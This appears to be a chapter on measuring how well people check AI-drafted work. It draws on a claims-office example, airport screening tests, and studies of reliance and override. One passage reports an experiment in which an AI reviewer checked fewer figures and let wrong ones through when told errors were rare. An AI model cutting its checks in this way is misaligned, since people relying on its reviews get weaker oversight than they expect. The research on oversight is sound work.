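The basic model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* describes one worker doing one task, with fixed abilities and an accurate idea of how often the AI is right. Real handlers work through a queue and may not know the tool's error rate. The model also leaves out the competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey linked to complacency.

Huang and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions by letting workers delegate part of the time, misjudge the AI, face tasks of varying difficulty, reuse part of a bad draft, or check in several rounds. The boundaries between manual work, checked delegation and blind delegation moved or blurred, but blind delegation could still harm the institution. This harmful delegation became more common when workers thought the AI was right 70% of the time but it was right only 65% of the time. All of these versions keep abilities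 fixed, so workers can't lose skill through lack of practice.

Another assumption is that reviewers find only real errors. In practice they also spoil good drafts, which raises the break-even catch rate. This matters for the paper's one use of real data, which comes from clinicians who read X-rays with and without AI. Huang and colleagues left out the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI reading. Clinicians also took longer on average with the AI than without it, and the calculation subtracts an estimate of the time they spent on the screen and data entry. The paper presents the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of whether people behave as the model predicts.

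A real test would change the effort or benefit of checking and measure whether people check more or less. If incentives drive checking, handlers should check more when they have more to lose from a missed error or can open the relevant page of the file with one click. If neither change made a difference, attention or habit would be a more likely explanation than incentives. Some existing evidence fits poorly with the incentive explanation, since the pilots studied by Mosier and her colleagues did no better when the researchers held them more accountable. But the pilots may have had little to lose in a simulator.

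Lijo's model also predicts that workers who trust a tool too much will finish faster and let more errors through, so the model would be wrong if overtrust made people both faster and more accurate. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The experiment shows that the prediction holds for an agent that follows stated costs, but human reviewers may not follow them.

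### Signs that checking will be weak

For a particular workflow, the models and the evidence suggest looking for these signs:

- Reviewers have a target for finished items, and the time they spend correcting a draft counts against it.
- Someone else bears the cost of a missed error, and the reviewer seldom hears about it.
- Wrong drafts are so rare that a reviewer can go for days without finding one.
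- Checking a fact means opening another system or redoing the calculation, while approval takes one click.
- Reviewers would find the work slow or difficult to do by hand, and have had little practice at spotting the tool's mistakes.
- The tool doesn't indicate which of its outputs are doubtful. Reviewers normally start with the least certain items, and *The Checking Problem* (2026) points out that without stated confidence they have nothing to sort by.
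- Managers rely on reviewers' confidence as evidence that checking works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

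## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Quotas and rare errors will probably make checking weak at the claims office. The office can't tell how weak by counting the corrections that handlers make, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. It can instead use *planted errors*, mistakes that it deliberately puts into the work to see whether reviewers find them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

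### The airport precedent

Airports have planted test items for screeners to catch for about 25 years. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing *threat image projection*, software that randomly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records how the screener responds. Officials hoped it would also make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them.

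*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The software added a fake item to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew about the tests. Screeners who reported a suspected weapon learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, they had to inspect the image again without it, in case the bag also held a real one. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

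The researchers compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray machines. Screeners found 79% of these items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. A screener's odds of finding a real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score on planted images. Planted images are therefore useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners catch. This is a bigger problem for the claims office, which needs planted errors that are as hard to find as real ones because it wants to compare its catch rate with a fixed 40%.

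### How to plant errors

The office should copy its planted errors from mistakes the tool has made. Someone who invents them will probably think of wrong sums and misspelt names but forget omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of notes for patients going home from hospital. The audit found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in.

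*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. Deciding whether an omission is an error is also harder. The emergency doctors left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote their notes by hand. The claims office might plant last year's excess, a clause from another policy, a payment that is too high and a missing paragraph on the right to appeal, in roughly the same proportions as in its error log.

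Each planted error needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement of AI output in science, recommends establishing the correct answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then introducing one known change. At the claims office, someone outside the handlers' team would check a draft against its file, save it and alter one thing. Without that check, the draft has a 5% chance of already containing another error. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case where the answer key was doubtful. Three people with AI help all disagreed with the recorded answer, but it depended on an earlier conversation they hadn't seen, so they weren't necessarily wrong.

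Suppose the office plants five errors a day for ten working days, or 50 in 4,000 drafts. Each handler gets a planted error every other day on average. The share of wrong drafts rises from 5% to about 6%, an increase handlers are unlikely to notice. The test drafts go into the ordinary queue in random order and count towards the daily target of 40.

No planted error should reach a customer. After sign-off, the mailing system holds each test letter and sends the saved correct version instead. The person who keeps the list confirms every evening that all five test letters have come back. Letters that can't wait, such as an offer of emergency housing, should stay out of the test.

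The office also has to decide before the test what counts as catching an error. If the draft states the wrong excess, a handler who sends it to her team leader with a note that the amount looks odd has caught the error, while one who only rewrites the greeting has missed it.

Handlers should know that tests take place and what the office will do with the results, but not which letters are tests. Secret testing would probably damage trust once somebody found out. The office should also avoid judging individuals on a handful of tests. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. If a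 test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*],

so doubling the number of images from 100 to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. The figures will differ at an office where people's abilities vary more or less than at the airport. But at one test every other day, a claims handler would need 200 working days to reach even 100.

### Catch rate, precision and F1

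The share of drafts that a reviewer judges correctly is a poor measure of checking. A handler who approved everything unread would judge 95% of the drafts correctly. Overall accuracy can also hide large changes in how well people do when the AI is wrong. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a Stanford and UK AI Security Institute study in which 416 participants checked AI answers, either alone or with one of two AI assistants. Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people working alone, 61.7% with one assistant and 64.5% with the other. But when the AI was wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, and people with an assistant only 20.6%.

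Three measures deal with errors directly:

- Catch rate = errors found / (errors found + errors missed)
- Precision = errors found / (errors found + false alarms)
- F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's objections that are justified. *F1* combines precision and catch rate into one number that is high only if both are. Suppose handlers review 200 prepared drafts, 50 of them wrong, and object to 35 of the wrong ones and 5 of the good ones. Their catch rate is 70%, their precision is 35/40, or 87.5%, and their F1 is 78%.

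F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. Reviewers who missed only 5 errors but raised 21 false alarms would also score 78%, though they would let through a third as many wrong letters. F1 also depends on how common errors are, and a quarter of the drafts in this exercise are wrong, compared with 5% in ordinary work. If the handlers checked drafts the same way on a normal day, they would catch 14 of the 20 wrong drafts and raise about 13 false alarms. Their precision would fall to just over half and their F1 to 60%. Reporting the catch rate and the number of false alarms separately is clearer, along with how many false alarms led a handler to spoil a good letter.

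The same measures work for automated checkers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in policy research. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors. About 18 months later, in July 2026, the catch rate reached 99% on test cases with a single error. An office that adds an AI checker can give it the same planted errors as the handlers and compare their results.

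### What a catch rate of 70% is worth

Suppose the handlers catch 35 of the 50 planted errors. Another 50 errors would probably have given a slightly different result, so the office needs a range. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives the 95% range for an observed share *p* of *n* errors as

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 56% to 81%, entirely above the break-even rate of 40%. If they catch 7 of 10, also 70%, the interval is about 40% to 89%, with the lower end just under 40%. The smaller test therefore doesn't clearly show that the letters are at least as accurate as they were before the tool.

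Even in the larger test, a catch rate above 40% is enough only if 40% is the right threshold. If handlers spoil some good drafts, or the old letters were better than the office thought, the break-even rate could be about 60%, which is within the larger test's range. If the office planted 200 errors and handlers caught 140, the range would narrow to between 63% and 76%, which is above 60%.

The formula also assumes that each catch or miss is independent. If two of the ten handlers approve everything unread, the misses cluster, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The office should spread the planted errors evenly across handlers. If a team leader or an automatic warning also checks the letters, the office can count the errors that get past everyone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies.

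### Live tests and separate exercises

Planting errors in live work shows how a handler checks drafts under real working conditions, such as late on a Friday with 12 letters still to go. In a separate exercise, she reviews prepared drafts knowing that some are wrong. Exercises are safer because nothing can reach a customer, and quicker because 50 errors fit into a few sessions. They also let everybody review the same drafts and make false alarms easier to count. In live work, a handler who objects to a draft with no planted error may have found a real one, and somebody has to open the file to find out.

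People who have been asked to find errors probably look harder, so an exercise is better evidence of what handlers can find than of what they normally find. Comparing exercise results with live work can help explain a poor result. If handlers catch 90% of errors in an exercise and 50% of similar ones in live work, they probably lack time or motivation. If they catch 50% in both, they may need training or better access to the file. *Known Good, Known Bad* includes such a comparison between neutral conditions and an explicit audit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for software made with generative AI, recommends periodically testing whether reviewers can still do the work without machine help.

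According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, American airports test screeners with annual proficiency reviews, fictional threats added to X-rays of real bags, and role players who carry prohibited items through checkpoints. A hospital that can't guarantee it will intercept a planted overdose should test reviewers only in exercises.

### Greek teachers and the wrong mark

Planted errors can also show whether people check a machine's work differently from a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw work with only one right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the proposed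 mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining gap averaged 1.39 points if teachers thought a colleague had given the mark and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The unadjusted difference is about 14%.

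When the mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.94 points under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. The label may still have had an effect, since the 95% interval runs from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

The gaps under the human label are at least as worrying. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have had a gap of 3 points, so even those checking a colleague removed only about half of the error on average, although they had a list showing which answers were right.

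Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI but don't trust leniency in the same way. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after marking, and they rated the AI below the human colleague for both harsh and lenient marks. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. However, some of these groups' intervals overlap with those for other teachers, and the paper advises caution about the differences.

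Since every proposed mark was wrong, a teacher who distrusted all of them would have done well, so the experiment also couldn't measure underreliance. A follow-up registered by the same researchers, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), examines whether explanations and context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. As a precaution based on the existing result, the claims office can plant payments that are too low as well as too high, since a low offer may look like careful work.

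### Checking figures from emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers on a task closer to the claims handler's. Each person saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the errors on kinds that language models had made on the same task.

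The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one. They also randomly chose half of the participants to be eligible for a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored participants on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

When people had to supply a correction, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. This fits the prediction that the claims office's quota will discourage handlers from finding mistakes. But people also raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though it didn't change in the fuller statistical analysis. The extra typing seems to have made people less willing to object to any figure, which is a problem mainly where a missed error does much more harm than a false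 alarm.

Neither the bonus nor the early impression of the AI made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Since the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, making people more sceptical might not have the same effect. But an office that lets its keenest AI users review the test drafts may get a lower catch rate than it would from the whole staff.

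The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. People caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. At those rates, a test with 80% typos and 20% rule errors would give an overall catch rate of 72%. Reversing the proportions would give 41%, even with the same reviewers working just as hard.

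### How planted-error tests mislead

Planted errors are often too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats from their own airport, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it was projected onto a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws get better at the test without getting better at finding weapons. An office that plants errors in documents creates the same problem if it types the wrong sum in a slightly different font, or always changes the same detail, such as the insurance excess.

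People also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over the four years, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. They suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. In *Covert Testing*, the US Transportation Security Administration describes designing harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones.

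Planting errors too often raises the catch rate because people find more errors when they expect them. In *Bias in the Loop*, more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Five planted errors a day is a modest addition to the claims office's 20 real ones, but if a better model made only two mistakes a day, most of the errors that handlers found would be planted.

Knowing about a test can also change how people check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to validate AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. During an announced test, workers know that somebody is paying attention. Even a warning may have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of participants warned about possible mistakes reported noticing some, against 82%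 of those who weren't warned. If the claims office tests for ten days and then stops, the catch rate may fall afterwards. Airports avoid this problem by testing continuously, so their results reflect normal working conditions.

Hypothetical cases have no real consequences. The Greek teachers' marks affected no real student, and their reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most controlled research on oversight is disconnected from practice because it uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. It isn't obvious which way artificial tasks bias the results, since people may take less care when nobody can be harmed, or more care when they have no other work waiting.

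The claims office can check whether its planted errors were realistic by rechecking a random sample of the letters it sent. If handlers add no errors to good drafts, a catch rate of 70% should leave about 1.5% of those letters wrong. If the recheck finds errors in 3%, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch.

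## Measuring when people follow the tool and when they overrule it

The easiest figure for the claims office to collect is the *acceptance rate*, the share of drafts that handlers approve. The *override rate* is the share they reject. On its own, a high acceptance rate could mean either that the tool is very good or that the handlers have stopped reading the drafts.

Suppose two handlers, Amy and Beth, decide whether customers' policies cover their leaks. Before opening each draft, they look quickly at the file and write down "covered" or "not covered". Over ten days, each handler's first answer differs from the draft in 100 cases. The draft is right in 80 of these and wrong in 20. First impressions are wrong far more often than the letters that handlers used to write in full. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling a draft makes a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right.

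Both handlers accept 85 of the 100 drafts. Amy accepts all 80 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so she ends with 95 correct answers. Beth accepts 68 right ones and 17 wrong ones, and ends with 71 correct answers, 9 fewer than if she had accepted every draft.

The acceptance rate also changes when the tool changes. If a new model got 95 of the 100 disputed cases right and Amy checked as before, her acceptance rate would rise from 85% to 96%. A manager might wrongly conclude that she had become careless.

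### Separating right advice from wrong

The better measures count right and wrong drafts separately:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Amy | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance given right advice | Right drafts accepted / all right drafts | 80/80 = 100% | 68/80 = 85% |
| Acceptance given wrong advice | Wrong drafts accepted / all wrong drafts | 5/20 = 25% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to match a right draft / all wrong first answers followed by a right draft | 80/80 = 100% | 68/80 = 85% |
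| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept despite a wrong draft / all right first answers followed by a wrong draft | 15/20 = 75% | 3/20 = 15% |

Beth accepts 85% of the right drafts and 85% of the wrong ones, so she does no better than chance at choosing which to overrule.

The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. In the example, the handler and the AI disagree at first in every case, so relative AI reliance equals acceptance given right advice. But suppose each handler also accepted 300 right drafts that matched her first answer. Beth's acceptance given right advice would rise to 368/380, or 97%, while her relative AI reliance would stay at 85%. In an office where most letters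 are routine, a high acceptance of right advice may only show that most cases are easy.

Overruling the tool improves the results if a handler corrects more drafts than she spoils. Amy corrects 15 wrong drafts and spoils no right ones. Beth corrects 3 and spoils 12, which leaves her with 9 fewer right answers than if she had accepted everything, and 24 fewer than Amy. She could recover 9 of those 24 by accepting every draft. The other 15 are the wrong drafts that Amy corrected, and to recover them Beth would have to get better at recognising wrong drafts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses from following the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

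A single combined score can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 people, adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI slightly more often, with no sign that people became better at spotting its mistakes.

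### Weight of advice

Many judgements are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards the tool's figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's, from the *weight of advice*, which is how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

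If a handler first estimates the cost of a new ceiling at £2,000, the tool estimates £3,000 and she settles on £2,400, the weight is 400/1,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the tool's, and it is erratic if the two are close. A handler who starts at £2,950, sees £3,000 and ends at £2,900 gets a weight of −1 for a trivial change.

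The best weight to give the tool's estimate depends on how accurate the handler and the tool are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, that weight is *h*²/(*h*² + *t*²), where *h* and *t* are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of her errors and the tool's. If hers are £600 and the tool's are £300, the best weight is 0.8, so a weight of 0.4 would be underreliance.

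### Asking for the person's own answer first

An office doesn't need to know what a handler would have decided alone to calculate how often she accepts the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. The relative measures, the switch fraction and the weight of advice all require her to give her own answer before she sees the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 collected answers this way.

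But asking for a first answer changes how people behave. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's predictions immediately, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. So a study that asks for first answers will probably find less overreliance and more underreliance than there is in normal work.

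The effect on the quality of the final answer is less clear. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance, though the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the AI, and the transcripts suggested that this influenced its analysis, which was meant to be independent. The claims office should therefore keep first answers where the tool can't read them.

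Handlers should also be able to answer "I don't know", since otherwise a guess that differs from the tool's advice counts as a disagreement. They need to answer before they see the advice. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake chose not to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% with it.

A compromise is to ask handlers for first answers on a random tenth of drafts. If they accept planted errors about as often on those drafts as on the rest, asking probably hasn't changed their behaviour much.

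### Danish doctors and the AI label

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. But professionals also ignore good advice. At the end of 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of six hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection (*AI adoption by human experts*, 2026). The physicians estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

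The researchers randomly split the physicians into two roughly equal groups. In one group, the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and in the other it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. They told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one.

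A positive result is therefore twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third of what they were. A physician who starts at 50% should move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one, whether the result comes from the AI or the dipstick.

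Dipstick results moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. AI results moved them by 7.6 points less, a reduction of 41%. The researchers also estimated how much weight physicians gave each result, where 1 is the correct weight under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

| Result | Dipstick | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Negative | 1.12 | 0.55 |

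At a weight of 0.55, a physician who starts at 50% moves to only 35% after a negative result, instead of 25%.

Much of the gap came from physicians who hardly used the AI. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Physicians who used the AI gave its positive results as much weight as the dipstick's, but still gave its negative results too little weight. This affected treatment too, as physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick.

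The physicians had already considered some of the information in the medical records the AI used, so they might reasonably have treated its result as only partly new. But it seems unlikely that they carefully allowed for this overlap, because they made little allowance for a more obvious one in a second stage, when they saw both an AI result and a dipstick result. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and these physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the two results were independent.

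The patients were hypothetical, and the physicians never learned whether the AI was right, so they might rely on it more with experience. The results also may not apply to drafting tools, because a handler who rejects a draft has to write another letter, while ignoring a prediction takes no effort.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and people who check facts online have underused them too. Professionals can also give AI too much weight. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classifications of patients over their own evidence.

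### When nobody knows the right answer

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich compared responses to two results of equal stated accuracy, so they didn't need to know whether any patient had an infection. Whoever plants an error knows the right answer. But in ordinary work, the office has to find out which drafts were right, and any measure it uses in place of the truth has its own bias.

An *expert panel* takes the majority view of several specialists. For the X-rays in *Who Goes First?*, 10 to 13 radiologists examined each image independently, and Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of them reported it. Agreement among the radiologists was weak, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. A majority can share a mistake, and someone who notices what most of the panel missed will be marked wrong.

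*Later outcomes* can show whether a decision was right in some cases. A urine culture confirms or rules out an infection within two to four days. The claims office has complaints and appeals, but underpaid customers are much more likely to complain than overpaid ones. If 10 letters offer too little, 10 offer too much, and half of the underpaid customers but none of the overpaid ones complain, the office learns of 5 of the 20 errors, all underpayments, so handlers who accept overly generous drafts will look more accurate than they are.

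In *double review*, a second person judges the same case. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored the answers without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them, and discussed any scores more than two points apart. Double review reduces careless mistakes, but two reviewers who learned the same misreading of the leak clause will agree on the wrong answer. A second reviewer who sees the tool's draft may also be swayed by it, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

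Even a few mistakes in the answer key can badly distort the results. Suppose 380 of Amy's 400 drafts are right and 20 are wrong, and the key is wrong for a random 5% of the 400. It will label 19 right drafts as wrong, all of which Amy accepted, and one wrong draft as right. Her measured acceptance of wrong advice will be about 63%, when the true figure is 25%. The office should therefore have someone recheck every case in which a handler appears to have accepted a wrong draft.

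Reliance is also harder to measure for letters, because there are many good ways to write one. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures of reliance come from tasks with a fixed right answer, which generative AI output often lacks. The office can partly get around this by recording separately whether the handler accepted the sum, the clause and the deadline, though tone will remain a matter of opinion.

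### Why trust surveys are not enough

Asking handlers how much they trust the tool would be much easier. But even if trust predicted the acceptance rate perfectly, Amy and Beth would give the same answer, because both accept 85 drafts out of 100.

Trust predicts behaviour only loosely. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the advice.

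Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Half of the people also saw the words behind its advice highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlighting and 30% without it, but average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. People who trusted the AI more followed more of both its right and its wrong advice, so raising trust would have corrected some mistakes and caused others.

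Some people rely heavily on tools they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for invented facts and shallow reasoning, but still used it heavily. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

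Surveys are more useful for explaining behaviour that the office has already measured. The Danish physicians who wrote that they distrusted the AI or couldn't see how it reached its results were less likely to use it. Those who mentioned its accuracy or that it drew on more data than they had were more likely to use it.

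## Reading the records that reviews leave

Planted errors and first answers take work to set up and cover only a sample of letters. Most offices also have records that take less work to get. The software that moves a letter from the drafting tool to the post room usually stores who approved it, when they opened and signed it, what they changed, any comment they wrote, and whether the office later sent a correction. These records cover every letter, including those written before anyone planned to study them. But they show only what people did in the system, and someone has to infer from that how they checked the letters.

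### Turning records into measures

Suppose the claims office collects its records for ten working days, in which 10 handlers approve 4,000 letters.

| Measure | How to calculate it | The claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Items that any person reviewed / all items | 3,920 opened before approval, or 98% |
| Silent approvals | Approvals without a written comment / all items | 3,700, or 92.5% |
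| Edit rate | Drafts that someone changed / all drafts | 160, or 4% |
| Load per reviewer | Items / reviewers | 40 letters a day |
| Time to approval | Median time from opening to sign-off | 8 minutes |
| Later reversals | Items corrected or withdrawn within 30 days / all items | 16, or 0.4% |

A *silent approval* is one given without a written comment. About 95% of the drafts are right, and a careful handler may have nothing to say about a correct letter, so a silent approval rate of 92.5% does not by itself show careless checking. The rate is more useful for comparing months, or handlers who do similar work.

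The edit rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If 5% of the drafts were wrong, there were about 200 wrong drafts, and handlers who changed 160 letters can't have corrected more than 160 of them, or 80%. The true figure is probably lower, because some edits only soften a greeting. If handlers had changed just 60 letters, the limit would be 30%. The office would then know, without planting any errors, that it had missed its break-even rate of 40%.

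A very short review time is good evidence that the handler didn't check, because nobody can compare a two-page letter with a claim file in 15 seconds. A long time proves little, since she may have left the letter open while she was at lunch. The share of approvals made in under one minute is therefore more informative than the median review time.

Reversals depend on somebody noticing the mistake. If handlers catch 70% of the 200 wrong drafts, 60 wrong letters go out, and the 16 corrections cover about a quarter of them. The office also has to count corrections over the same 30 days after each letter is sent, or last week's letters will look better than last month's because there has been less time to notice their mistakes.

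### What a pull request is

The best records of this kind come from software. Programmers on a project keep their code in a shared store called a *repository*. To change the code, a programmer submits a *pull request*, which contains the proposed change and a short description. Colleagues can compare the old and new lines, comment, ask for corrections and approve the change. *Merging* the pull request makes the change part of the shared code. If the change causes trouble, someone can *revert* it, which means undoing it with another pull request. Platforms such as GitHub record who took each step and when.

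Code review differs from review in the claims office in two ways. The code reviewer is normally a colleague of the person submitting the change, whereas the claims handler reviews a draft she requested herself. Programmers can also run automatic tests, and can often fix a mistake before it affects any customer.

### A company that ordered twice as many changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

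Developers had started using AI tools in different months, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate how much of this came from AI. They compared proportional changes. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 33, while colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 22, the estimate is that using AI multiplied her monthly pull requests by 33/22, or 1.5.

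Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as she used it more. By April 2026, the two gains together had brought output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The gain from heavier use is less certain, because productive developers also use AI more. Output roughly doubled overall, but the rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, mostly in early 2026, so comparing developers can't show what caused it. It could include AI's effects on everyone, such as those from AI reviewers or from tools missing from the usage logs. He et al. therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

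Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two stricter methods compared AI users only with developers who hadn't yet started using AI. They gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. By early 2026 almost everyone had started, so few developers remained for comparison. The usage logs were also imperfect. Of the 113 developers recorded as never having used AI, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

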